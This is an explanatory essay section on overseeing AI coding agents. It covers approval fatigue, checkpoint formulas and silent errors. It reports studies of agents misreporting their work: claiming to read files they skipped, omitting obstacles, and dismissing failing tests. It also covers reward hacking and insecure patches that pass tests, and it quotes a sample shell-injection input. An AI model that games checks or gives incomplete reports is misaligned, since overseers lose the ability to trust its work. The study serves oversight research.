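| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier wrongly allowed. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Using both would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. Panko's spreadsheet inspectors also tended to miss the same errors as one another.

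Reviewing more prompts seems to make people worse at catching dangerous commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who approve without reading also get through prompts faster, so they may be overrepresented among those who got that far. The classifier's refusal rate stayed about the same throughout.

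The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so real users may be more careful, but knowing they were being evaluated may also have made the testers more careful. The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would score 100% and be useless, and Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands its classifier would have blocked in this experiment. Anthropic also sells the product. Simon Willison accepted the main result in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), writing that "confirmation fatigue is real", but noted that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about its resistance to attacks.

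The danger was visible in the text of these commands, so a professional who read one carefully could probably have recognised it. The testers' main problem was apparently that they had stopped reading. A reviewer who reads every line of a billing program can still miss a wrong tax rule, because the code doesn't show which rule the company wanted.

### What users approve, and when they interrupt

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because if only one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those rejections must reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan. Still, people seem to engage more with one decision about the whole task than with each of many small ones.

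Many users no longer review an agent's small decisions. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

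People reject much more when they review code in a project they know well. In 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 tasks that 16 experienced open-source developers did in their own projects. With AI allowed, the developers accepted less than 44% of the code it generated and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The tools were weaker than today's. METR also didn't plant any defects, so we can't tell from the result how many errors the developers missed.

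Experience changes how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

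Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That fits the data, but a simpler partial explanation is that people who have turned off approval prompts can only stop a bad action by interrupting. Without knowing how many errors the agent made, nobody can tell whether interrupting 9% of turns catches most of them or very few.

People's reasons for interrupting an agent show what they notice. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, sorted by Anthropic's own model, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A wrong calculation is easier to miss than a stuck agent, which is as obvious as a burst tyre.

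### Code that hides its own failure

Some code is hard to review because it looks careful. This five-line Python function saves a customer's order:

```python
def save_order(order):
    try:
        database.save(order)
    except Exception: pass
    return "ok"
```

The code under `try` attempts to save the order. If the database is down, the save raises an exception, an error signal that would normally stop the program. The `except` line catches the exception, and `pass` does nothing with it. The function then returns "ok", so the customer sees a confirmation for an order that was never saved.

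The function works correctly whenever the database does, so a test with a working database will pass. A busy reviewer may also be reassured to see that the code handles errors. Without the `try` and `except`, the function would be shorter and would stop visibly when the save failed. A related habit is to return a default value. If a function returns a tax rate of 0 when it can't reach the tax table, the company sends invoices without tax.

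Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, gives a similar example and argues that AI tends to write such code. AIRA is a scanner that uses fixed rules to find patterns of this kind in code. Parris ran it on 955 files attributed to AI agents and 955 written by people, matched by programming language and file size. It found 415 high-severity patterns in the AI files (0.435 per file) and 231 in the human files (0.242 per file), a ratio of 1.8. The AI files had more in all three languages tested. The clearest difference was in exception handling, with 263 failures in the AI files and 185 in the human files. The human files did worse on unsupervised background tasks, and the two groups were about equal on several other checks.

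The scanner counts suspicious patterns, and some of them are deliberate. A news site may sensibly load its front page without the weather if the weather service is down. Parris didn't measure how often the flagged code went on to cause harm, or whether reviewers would have missed it. The matching didn't cover what the programs were for, which could matter a lot, since a payment system needs different error handling from a small script. In an earlier pilot with 300 files on each side, the AI files had only 1.3 times as many high-severity patterns, with practically no difference in Python, where the larger comparison found its biggest ratio. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, even if its direction is right.

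Parris also proposes a cause. AI developers train models partly on human ratings, and raters probably penalise a crashing program more heavily than one that returns a slightly wrong answer. Training could therefore teach models to avoid visible failure. The explanation is plausible but untested. Parris suggests comparing a model before and after that training on the same tasks, which would be a much better test than comparing files from different projects.

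Parris also had a language model look for the same patterns. The scanner marked one file as failing 7 checks and another as failing 8, and the model passed the code on all of them. Parris takes this as a sign that AI reviewers miss the same problems as AI programmers. But this assumes the scanner was always correct, and the model may have been right about some of the code.

### The agent's own report

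In a Level 3 car, the user can look away because the system monitors itself and signals when it needs help. An agent's nearest equivalents are its questions during the work and its report at the end. Claude Code asks questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Anthropic, it most often stops to offer a choice of approaches (35%), collect test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), get missing credentials (12%) or get approval (11%). None of these requests alerts the user to a mistake in finished work.

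A supervisor often reads only the agent's final report. Pipeline Mag's *The Coding Agent's Self-Report Covers One Action in Eleven* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a study by Obada Kraishan and Kulsawasd Jitkajornwanich of 5,851 real coding sessions. The agents took about 61 actions per session on average, and their reports covered about one in eleven. This low coverage doesn't prove the reports were bad, since a good summary leaves out most routine steps. More worryingly, the reports drifted back towards the original plan most strongly in the sessions where the agent had abandoned it, so a supervisor would read about roughly the work they had expected. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich call the reports thin but don't call them false, because their validation check failed.

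A benchmark can test whether an agent's report is misleading, because its designers know what the agent should have done. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) had 12 agents review sets of code files or documents, and compared their reports with logs of what they had opened. In two-thirds of runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. So roughly half of all runs ended with a report that hid the fact that files had been skipped. In these runs, agents missed planted defects almost twice as often as in runs where they opened every file.

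Agents can also read the right material and still wrongly approve it. The software project assay in *Agent Refactor Reporting* gave agents a finished refactor (a reorganisation of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged) with one check secretly removed. When the code had only moved, and the old and new versions lined up in the log, agents restored the check in 36 of 36 sessions. When the refactor was a 2,782-line rewrite, they restored it in 8 of 74 sessions, often after declaring the work complete.

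Length may not be the main reason. Agents also did badly on a 693-line rewrite, restoring the check in 2 of 17 sessions, but they succeeded in all 11 sessions on a rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule. The sessions don't isolate the cause, but an omission should be easier to notice when every old line has a visible counterpart. A company can ask its agents to arrange their changes that way for human reviewers too.

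Newer models don't necessarily report more fully. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, in two tests they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the behaviour in its own section, "Blocker Deception".

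*What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) repeats a headline from the news site The New Stack that Astra is "twice as likely" to hide coding failures. A supervisor needs to know the actual rates, because a rise from 1% to 2% calls for a very different response than a rise from 20% to 40%. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that both models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. A customer who looked only at the overall results could easily miss that the reports had become less complete.

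An agent that doesn't mention a missing file is like a Level 3 car that detects a failed radar sensor but doesn't ask the user to take over. Instructions can help here only because the agent has already encountered the problem.

### Approvals that nobody hears about again

Whether reviewers improve with practice may depend on two conditions for reliable intuition, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had studied the errors in expert judgement, and Klein, from an opposing tradition, had studied its successes, for example among firefighters. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and that people must have enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

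Kahneman later used driving as an example in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Drivers quickly learn how hard to brake before a bend because they can tell immediately, at every bend, whether they braked correctly. Harbour pilots work in an equally regular environment, but large ships respond so slowly that pilots learn to steer them much less well from experience alone.

A reviewer of agent work gets less feedback than the harbour pilot, who eventually sees where the ship goes. In an invented example, a reviewer checks 1,000 changes, of which 50 contain a defect. The reviewer catches 20 of the defective changes and approves the other 30. Over the next few months, 3 of those 30 cause trouble that someone traces back to the approval. The reviewer now knows of 23 defects and remembers catching 20 of them, so the success rate appears to be 87% when it is actually 40%. A similar gap will appear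 wherever most missed errors stay hidden.

Reviewers also get lopsided feedback. If a reviewer rejects a good change, a colleague will probably complain the same day, but if the reviewer approves a bad one, nobody complains until the defect surfaces, perhaps years later, when the reviewer may have left the company. Reviewers who learn from this feedback will therefore tend to approve more changes.

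The first condition is also doubtful. An agent's errors may follow patterns that a reviewer could learn, but companies replace the underlying model every few months, and the patterns can change with it. A reviewer who had come to rely on GPT-6 Astra to report missing files would have had to stop relying on that with GPT-6.2.

### Practising on planted errors

A company can create the missing feedback by planting errors in the review queue. A reviewer gets a change with a known defect, decides whether to approve it, and finds out immediately whether they were right. Airports do this with X-ray screeners. The machine sometimes adds the image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test.

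Planting errors also means reviewers see errors more often, which matters because people are bad at finding things they seldom see. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In later experiments, Wolfe and others found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert when targets became rare again. Searching a picture is different from reading code, so this is encouraging but indirect evidence for training reviewers this way.

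The same errors can measure how much reviewers miss. Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed a version of this for software in the early 1970s:

total real defects ≈ real defects found ÷ share of planted defects found

If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted defects (60%) and 30 real ones, the code probably contained about 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 real defects, so about 20 remain. The estimate is rough because only 20 defects were planted. The reviewers' true success rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%, which puts the total number of real defects between 37 and 83.

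The formula also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. People tend to plant errors they can easily think of, such as a reversed sign or a deleted line, which may be easier to find than a subtle misunderstanding of what the customer wanted. The formula would then underestimate how many real errors remain. Planting copies of errors that the company's agents have made would be more realistic, but it would still leave out the kinds of error that nobody has discovered.

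Planting defects takes care and staff time, since someone must make sure that none reaches the finished program. It is probably wasted on errors that a machine can find. A scanner can flag every `except Exception: pass` in a program, which leaves reviewers free to practise on errors that require knowing what the code is for.

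## Supercomputers and the price of errors that do not stop the machine

Planting defects takes staff time, and so does every other check on an agent's work, so a company has to decide how often to check. Supercomputer operators have a formula for this. They distinguish *fail-stop* errors, which halt the job at once, from silent ones, such as a stored 0 that flips to a 1.

### Errors that halt the job

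A physics simulation may run for weeks on thousands of processors. Even if each processor fails once in ten years, a job that uses 10,000 of them will have a failure about every nine hours. To avoid starting over, the job regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of its whole state. After a failure, it reloads the latest checkpoint and continues.

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time but reduces the work that must be repeated after an error. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues derive the best compromise in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*. Let C be the time it takes to save a checkpoint, W the working time between checkpoints, and λ (lambda) the number of errors per second.

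Each stretch of work needs one checkpoint, which adds C/W to the running time. Some errors strike just after a checkpoint and others just before the next one, so on average an error destroys half a stretch of work, or W/2. The total is:

overhead = C/W + λW/2

As W grows, the first cost falls and the second rises. The sum is smallest where its slope is zero, at −C/W² + λ/2 = 0, which gives:

best W = √(2C/λ)

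At this interval, the time spent saving checkpoints equals the expected time spent redoing work lost to errors. J. W. Young published the rule in 1974, and J. T. Daly later refined it. The rule is an approximation that works when checkpoints are quick and errors are far apart. It ignores the time needed to replace a failed processor and reload the checkpoint, because that time is the same whatever the interval.

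### Errors that leave it running

Nobody knows to reload a checkpoint after a silent error. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, therefore added a verification before each checkpoint. The job saves its state only if the verification passes. Otherwise, it returns to the previous checkpoint, which was also verified before it was saved.

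With V as the time a verification takes, the regular cost rises to (C + V)/W. The loss per error also doubles, from W/2 to W. If a processor crashes 10 minutes into a 50-minute stretch, the job stops and loses 10 minutes of work. If a bit flips at the same moment, the job runs for another 40 minutes before the verification fails, and then has to repeat all 50. It would have to repeat all 50 even if the bit had flipped in the last minute, because the verification doesn't reveal when the error happened. So:

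overhead = (C + V)/W + λW

best W = √((C + V)/λ)

Suppose a job suffers one error a day (λ = 1/86,400 per second), a checkpoint takes 60 seconds and a verification takes 30. The last column shows what would happen if verification took no time:

| | Fail-stop error | Silent error | Silent error, free verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best interval | 54 minutes | 46 minutes | 38 minutes |
| Saving and verifying | 1.9% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
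| Repeating lost work | 1.9% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| Total overhead | 3.7% | 6.5% | 5.3% |

The silent error causes a loss 2.7 percentage points larger than the fail-stop error does. More than half of that difference comes from finding the error late and would remain even if verification took no time.

A quick verification is worth running more often than the job saves its state. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues calculated that two extra verifications between checkpoints reduce the overhead if each takes less than a third as long as a checkpoint. In this example, the extra verifications would cut the overhead from 5.5% to 4.9% if each took 6 seconds, but raise it from 6.5% to 6.8% if each took 30 seconds.

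### When the latest checkpoint is corrupt too

These formulas assume that verification catches every error. If it misses one, the job saves a corrupt checkpoint, and reloading that checkpoint brings the error back. The job then has to restart from a checkpoint saved before the error.

More frequent checkpoints don't solve this. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) shows that when errors surface only after a delay, the best interval is still approximately Young's, however long the delay. Suppose a company backs up a database every night and discovers an agent's bad change after 21 days. Restoring the last sound backup discards about 21.5 days of work on average. Hourly backups would reduce that only to 21 days and half an hour, so the company has to find the error sooner to lose much less.

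Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, worked out how many checkpoints to keep when a check can miss recent errors. They studied calculations that repeat the same step many times, and assumed that an error grows until the check is certain to catch it, after at most D steps. With a checkpoint every M steps:

checkpoints to keep = (D − 1)/M, rounded up, + 1

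The simplest version keeps two checkpoints, D − 1 steps apart. When a check passes, any error from before the newer checkpoint would have shown up by now, so the job can delete the older one. When a check fails, the job goes back to the older one. In simulations with D = 70, this version was the most efficient when errors occurred at most about once in 900 steps. With more frequent errors, shorter intervals and more checkpoints worked better.

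A company can use the same formula to decide how many backups to keep. If the monthly close of the accounts reliably exposes every error within 35 days, a company that backs up weekly needs six copies (34/7, rounded up to 5, plus 1). If it keeps only four, it could discover an error after its last good copy is gone.

D is hard to know. In a physics simulation, one wrong number affects its neighbours at the next step, so the damage spreads and becomes easier to detect. An error in a supplier's bank account number doesn't grow, and a weekly check with no rule for it will pass it every time. No practical number of backups would be enough for defects like the 19-year-old Linux bug.

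### Processors that miscalculate

*Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) described processor cores (the calculating units in a modern processor) at Google that sometimes returned wrong results with no other symptom. Google called these cores "mercurial". Programmers had long assumed that a broken processor would crash or report a fault.

*Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post that quotes the Google paper at length, reports a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Google noticed them after a correct change to a basic software library made its servers use some rare instructions more often, and a small group of machines began to give wrong answers. One core made an encryption error that cancelled itself out when the same core decrypted the data, but decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish. The round-trip check on an edited ledger can also miss an error that cancels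 itself out.

The same post describes a case at Facebook in which a program calculated file sizes before unpacking compressed files. On one core, raising 1.1 to the power of 53 gave 0 instead of 156, although 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly gave 142. The program skipped any file whose size came out as 0, so those files were missing from the database. The machine's logs showed nothing wrong. To find the cause, engineers had to reduce a program that reproduced the fault from 430,000 lines to 60.

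Later reports suggest that such faults are routine in large data centres. Meta (2025), Facebook's parent company, put their frequency at about one per thousand devices. According to Meta (2022), short tests running alongside normal work found 70% of the faults within 15 days, while tests run during maintenance could take about six months to find the same ones. But only the maintenance tests could find the other 30%, so Meta recommends using both.

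Training an AI model is especially vulnerable to silent errors because thousands of processors share their results at every step. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions in training Meta's Llama 3, and affected Google's Gemini training every week or two. Both figures exclude errors that nobody traced. Meta writes that silent errors create an "illusion of progress", in which training appears to continue without improving the model, and that the effects can take weeks or months to observe. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some errors fade as training continues while others do permanent damage, and that the errors causing the largest initial disturbance aren't necessarily the most harmful.

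The most detailed evidence on GPUs, the processors used to train AI models, comes from ByteDance, which created TikTok. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 GPUs that had silently corrupted data there. Tests before installation had exposed only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs, because many faults appear only with particular operations and input values.

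In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same checkpoint. The model's error rate jumped at different points in six of them, while others ran normally. A software bug would usually have caused the jump at the same point each time. Engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect the hardware, and the job may save corrupt checkpoints in the meantime. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that visibly affects only one step in 10,000 will corrupt at least ten checkpoints before it shows.

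To find the fault, the engineers replay the suspect work on two groups of GPUs and compare the results. Given the same input, two healthy groups should produce identical bits, provided the software always adds numbers in the same order. This check slows the replay by only 3%, and training can resume within an hour once the engineers isolate the faulty group.

### Using the formulas for agents

The trade-off between checking and redoing work applies to agents too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) calculates at which steps of an agent's plan a person should check the work to minimize the total time they spend confirming it, locating and correcting errors, and redoing later steps. *Sherlock* (2025) describes a system that verifies an agent's output in the background while the agent continues, and returns to the last verified output if a check fails. This cut running time by up to 48.7% compared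 with waiting for every check.

However, extra checkpoints can be useless for agents. In the *RippleCP* (2026) experiments, a coding agent's first checkpoint saved 100 seconds per task, but a second checkpoint one step later saved nothing.

The formulas probably give intervals that are too long for checking agents, because they include only lost computing time. Nobody acts on a simulation's results until it finishes, but customers may pay an agent's wrong prices at once. Suppose that each minute an error stands does as much harm as repeating six minutes of work. An error stands for half the interval W on average, so the loss per error rises from W to W + 6 × W/2, or 4W. The best interval in the earlier example then falls by half, from 46 minutes to 23.

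A larger difference is that the formulas treat errors as independent random events. Even hardware errors aren't quite independent. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues note that a failing cooling system can bring down one processor after another, and that a study of nine supercomputers found periods of frequent failures in all of them. Agents' errors are much less independent. Repeating a calculation usually gives the right answer if the error was a bit flipped by chance, but an agent that misunderstands a tax rule may well make the same mistake again after returning to a checkpoint. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses part of this problem by letting an agent keep information from its failed attempts when it returns to an earlier state, though this helps only after someone or something has recognised the failure.

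Comparing two runs is also a weaker check for agents. Benoit and colleagues can neglect the chance that two faulty calculations will give the same wrong result, but copies of one AI model often make the same mistake. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested models on the card game Hanabi and found that copies of one model misjudged a teammate together far more often than independent errors would predict. Four different Claude models misjudged a teammate together in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of Claude Opus, even though the mixed models were less accurate individually. Using different models therefore helps, but these models come from the same company and may share many blind spots.

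### What a checkpoint can't restore

When a simulation reloads a checkpoint, nothing outside the computer has changed. But an agent may already have sent emails or paid invoices, and colleagues may have made decisions based on its figures. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) points out that restoring a file on the agent's computer doesn't take back confidential information disclosed to somebody else.

Rollback can add to the damage. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that makes a payment, returns to a checkpoint from before the payment, and tries again. The agent generates a new reference number the second time, so the bank treats the retry as a separate transaction and pays twice. The paper surveyed 12 major agent frameworks, and none guaranteed that an action would happen exactly once.

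The usual substitute for rollback is compensation, a second action that offsets the first, such as a refund. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compensation can also fail. A supplier who receives a payment by mistake may refuse to return it, and a correction sent three weeks later won't reverse a decision a manager has already carried out.

Compensating for an error also requires knowing which actions it affected. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between tasks, found that rollback was their rarest capability, and that reversing outside effects such as payments was rarer still. Most of the systems didn't record which later actions had relied on a given memory, so if that memory turned out to be wrong, nobody could list the decisions that needed repair.

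An action that can't be undone therefore needs a check before it happens, rather than checks at some calculated best interval. A company can let an agent prepare 50 payments and check them together, as long as no money moves until the check has passed.

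## Coding agents whose work passes the tests and is wrong

A developer can test a code change before it affects anyone, which is impossible with a payment. Software teams automated this testing long before coding agents existed, and agents now rely on it heavily.

### Minutes instead of weeks

Most teams keep one shared copy of their code and protect it with *continuous integration* (CI). When a person or an agent proposes a change, a server builds the program with the change and runs the project's tests, which are small programs that call the code and compare its results with expected answers. The tests usually take minutes. If one fails, most teams block the change until somebody fixes it.

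Tests can find errors much faster than customer complaints do. Suppose an agent makes one coding error a day and users take 21 days on average to find each one, so about 21 are undiscovered at any time. If tests catch 80% of new errors within ten minutes and users find the rest as slowly as before, the mean time to find an error falls to about 0.2 × 21 = 4.2 days, leaving about four undiscovered. The tests can't detect those four, so they will pass whether or not the errors have been fixed.

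A test needs an oracle, which is usually the expected answer that someone wrote into it. The oracle has to cover the property that is wrong, and it can't come from the same misunderstanding as the code. Suppose a shop ships orders of $50 or more for free and charges $5 for the rest. An agent writes this function:

```python
def shipping(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

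It also writes two tests, which check for free shipping on an $80 order and a $5 charge on a $20 order. Both pass, and together they run every line of the function. But neither covers an order of exactly $50, which is wrongly charged $5 for shipping because the function uses "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to".

Now suppose the agent has read the rule as "more than $50" and adds a test for $50. The new test expects a $5 charge, so it passes too. It covers the right case, but its expected answer is wrong in the same way as the code.

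When a program runs normally but breaks a rule about how it should behave, programmers call the error a logic bug. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best.

When an agent makes an error, one of three things can happen:

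- **An existing test catches it.** The agent sees the failure within minutes and can try again.
- **Only a hidden test catches it.** The tests available to the agent pass, but one that somebody kept from it fails. Most coding benchmarks work this way.
- **No test covers it.** Someone has to find the error by reading the code or scanning it, or when it causes harm.

### Five wrong patches out of five

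Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, measured how often agents submit work that fails tests they haven't seen. Four models each attempted 50 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Every model made five separate attempts at each bug, starting from a fresh copy of the code. A patch counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests:

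| Model | Runs with a patch | Runs with a correct patch | Tasks with five wrong patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

Ranking the models by finished runs would put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini fixed more bugs than GPT-5. When Gemini failed, it often got stuck repeating the same commands and submitted nothing, which a supervisor can see. GPT-5 always submitted a patch. On 19 tasks, all five of its patches were wrong, and these tasks account for 68% of its failed runs.

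In one of these tasks, the astronomy library Astropy was silently converting certain data to another type. The correct fix was to remove the conversion, a change of four lines. In all five runs, GPT-5 instead kept the conversion and added a warning that it would be removed in the future.

GPT-5's wrong patches for the same task also resembled one another. Their text overlap averaged 0.27, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 for patches to unrelated tasks. This difference is weak evidence of a repeated misreading, because any two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same file. The Astropy patches are stronger evidence.

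Mehta also told GPT-5 to write a failing test before it edited any code. Its success rate barely changed, from 44.4% to 44.0%, and the number of tasks with five wrong patches fell only from 19 to 16. One would expect this if the agent had misread the bug report, since it would then write a test for the wrong behaviour.

In another experiment, the agent received a report of a bug that had already been fixed, so the right response was to change nothing. All four models edited code that was already correct in at least 60% of runs.

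These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. The results also don't separate patches that broke existing tests, which CI would have blocked, from patches that failed only the hidden tests.

### Why running it again doesn't help

Running an agent several times and comparing the results works against random slips. If GPT-5 had had the same 44.4% chance of success in every run on every task, all five patches would have been wrong on about 3 of the 50 tasks:

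chance of five failures = 0.556⁵ ≈ 0.05

The actual number was 19. Some of the excess is due to harder tasks. But a vote among five runs can't help when all five patches are wrong, and a supervisor may take their similarity as a sign that they are right.

Extra attempts are useful when a test can reliably identify a correct one. If a test picked out the correct patch whenever one of three GPT-5 runs produced it, the success rate would rise from 44% to 58%. If the runs failed independently, it would rise to 83%. Choosing perfectly among all five runs would reach only 62%, because none of them produced a correct patch for 19 of the tasks.

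Different models can misread a task in the same way. In the Astropy task, Claude also added a warning in all five of its runs. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models submitted a wrong patch in all five runs, and eight tasks were not solved by any model in any run. On 16 other tasks, only one model was wrong every time, so comparing its patches with a second model's could have raised a doubt.

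Human programmers have the same problem. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students independently write a program from the same specification, then ran every version on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

### Agents that test their own work

Each of Mehta's tasks was a single request. In ordinary development, an agent extends code it wrote earlier, including any errors in it. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on this kind of work. It took 73 features from the histories of open-source projects and divided their development into 263 stages. For one feature, the agent first adds a command that starts a task, then one that starts a task and waits for it to finish, then support for file uploads.

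Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agent received only the next request, not the results. The researchers, most of whom work at Tencent, call this L4 and compare their levels to those of driving automation. At their L1, the user tells the agent how to repair a failed stage. Level 4 in J3016, the driving automation standard, also does not rely on the human to report failures, but it requires the system to detect its own.

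The agents were poor at that. They ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. The share for all stages was 50.4%. For every 1,000 stages, that gives:

| How the stage ended | Passed hidden tests | Failed hidden tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own tests passing | 389 | 349 | 738 |
| Any other way | 115 | 147 | 262 |
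| Total | 504 | 496 | 1,000 |

About 70% of the failed stages (349 of 496) ended with the agent's own tests passing. A supervisor who used those tests to decide which stages to check would do little better than choosing at random.

The result of the previous stage was a much better guide to whether a stage was correct. Among stages that ended with passing self-tests, 71.3% were correct when the previous stage had passed and 24.5% when it had failed. The agent did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

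Unnoticed errors made whole features much harder to finish. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of features. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 83.6% of first stages and completing 49.3% of features.

Sometimes the agent's own tests failed and the agent dismissed the failure. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, agents attributed the failure to a problem that was unrelated to their change or older than it. They had checked this in only 23 of those stages, by running the same test on the code they started from. A CI server that runs the same test would block the change regardless of the agent's explanation.

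More thorough testing helped only a little. Agents tested every stated requirement in 68.4% of stages, and 54.9% of those stages passed the hidden tests. In 239 stages, the hidden tests failed even though the agent's own tests covered all the requirements and passed, and no earlier failure had caused this. More than half of these failures came from wrong logic or a misread specification.

The hidden tests seem to have been fair. In a sample of 60 of these stages, the specifications stated the expected behaviour outright in 34 and implied it in 12. In the other 14, it followed from the existing code.

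Some of the failures would be visible in practice. In 236 of the 1,304 failed stages, the hidden tests didn't compile, often because the agent had left out a required function or given it the wrong type. Other code that used the function would break immediately.

### Patches that leave the security hole open

A hidden test can catch only the errors it covers. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for errors that no test covered. They ran seven agent systems on 150 security tasks, such as repairing a known vulnerability, and obtained 1,030 valid results. A code scanner and a risk score flagged 252 patches that had passed the available tests. The researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed that 170 still had a security flaw.

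In one task, a program built a shell command from a user's text. Suppose the program resizes pictures and a user enters `photo.png; rm -r uploads` as a file name. The shell treats the semicolon as the end of one command, so it resizes the photo and then deletes the uploads folder. The agent's patch limited the text's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous call in place. The tests passed because they used only harmless inputs.

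In 48.2% of the 170 cases, the agent omitted a necessary protection, as it did here. In another 21.2%, it added one that an attacker could get around. In the remaining 30.6%, the repair introduced a new flaw, such as a password written directly into the code.

Several of the systems give copies of the model different roles, including reviewer. In 87 of the 115 confirmed cases from these systems, the flaw fit a pattern in which a reviewer failed to stop it. In one case, the planning agent's plan didn't restrict which files a user could open, the coding agent followed the plan, and the reviewer checked only that the program worked. But Bai and colleagues collected only flaws that survived to the end, so we can't tell how many the reviewers caught.

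The 170 cases also can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the researchers chose many of the tasks to find particular kinds of flaw and reviewed only patches that their tools had flagged. All seven systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The cases are most useful as examples of what ordinary tests leave out.

### Benchmark failures and later repairs

Agents' changes to real projects need repair far less often than one might expect from these benchmarks. In their comparison of merged pull requests, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.7% of the agents' requests needed a fix within 30 days. Most had presumably passed their projects' tests before being merged.

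The gap exists partly because projects reject some bad changes before merging them, and much everyday work is easier than a benchmark task. A 30-day count also misses errors that surface later. The true share of faulty changes is probably well above 3.7%, but it could be far below the benchmark failure rates.

### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can also pass a test without trying to meet its purpose. Suppose a test expects $6.40 in tax on an $80 order, and the code returns $8. The agent could correct the calculation, or it could make the function return 6.40 every time. The second approach is *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Human and AI judges can miss such shortcuts, so Efroni modified an existing coding benchmark to include shortcuts whose use a program can detect.

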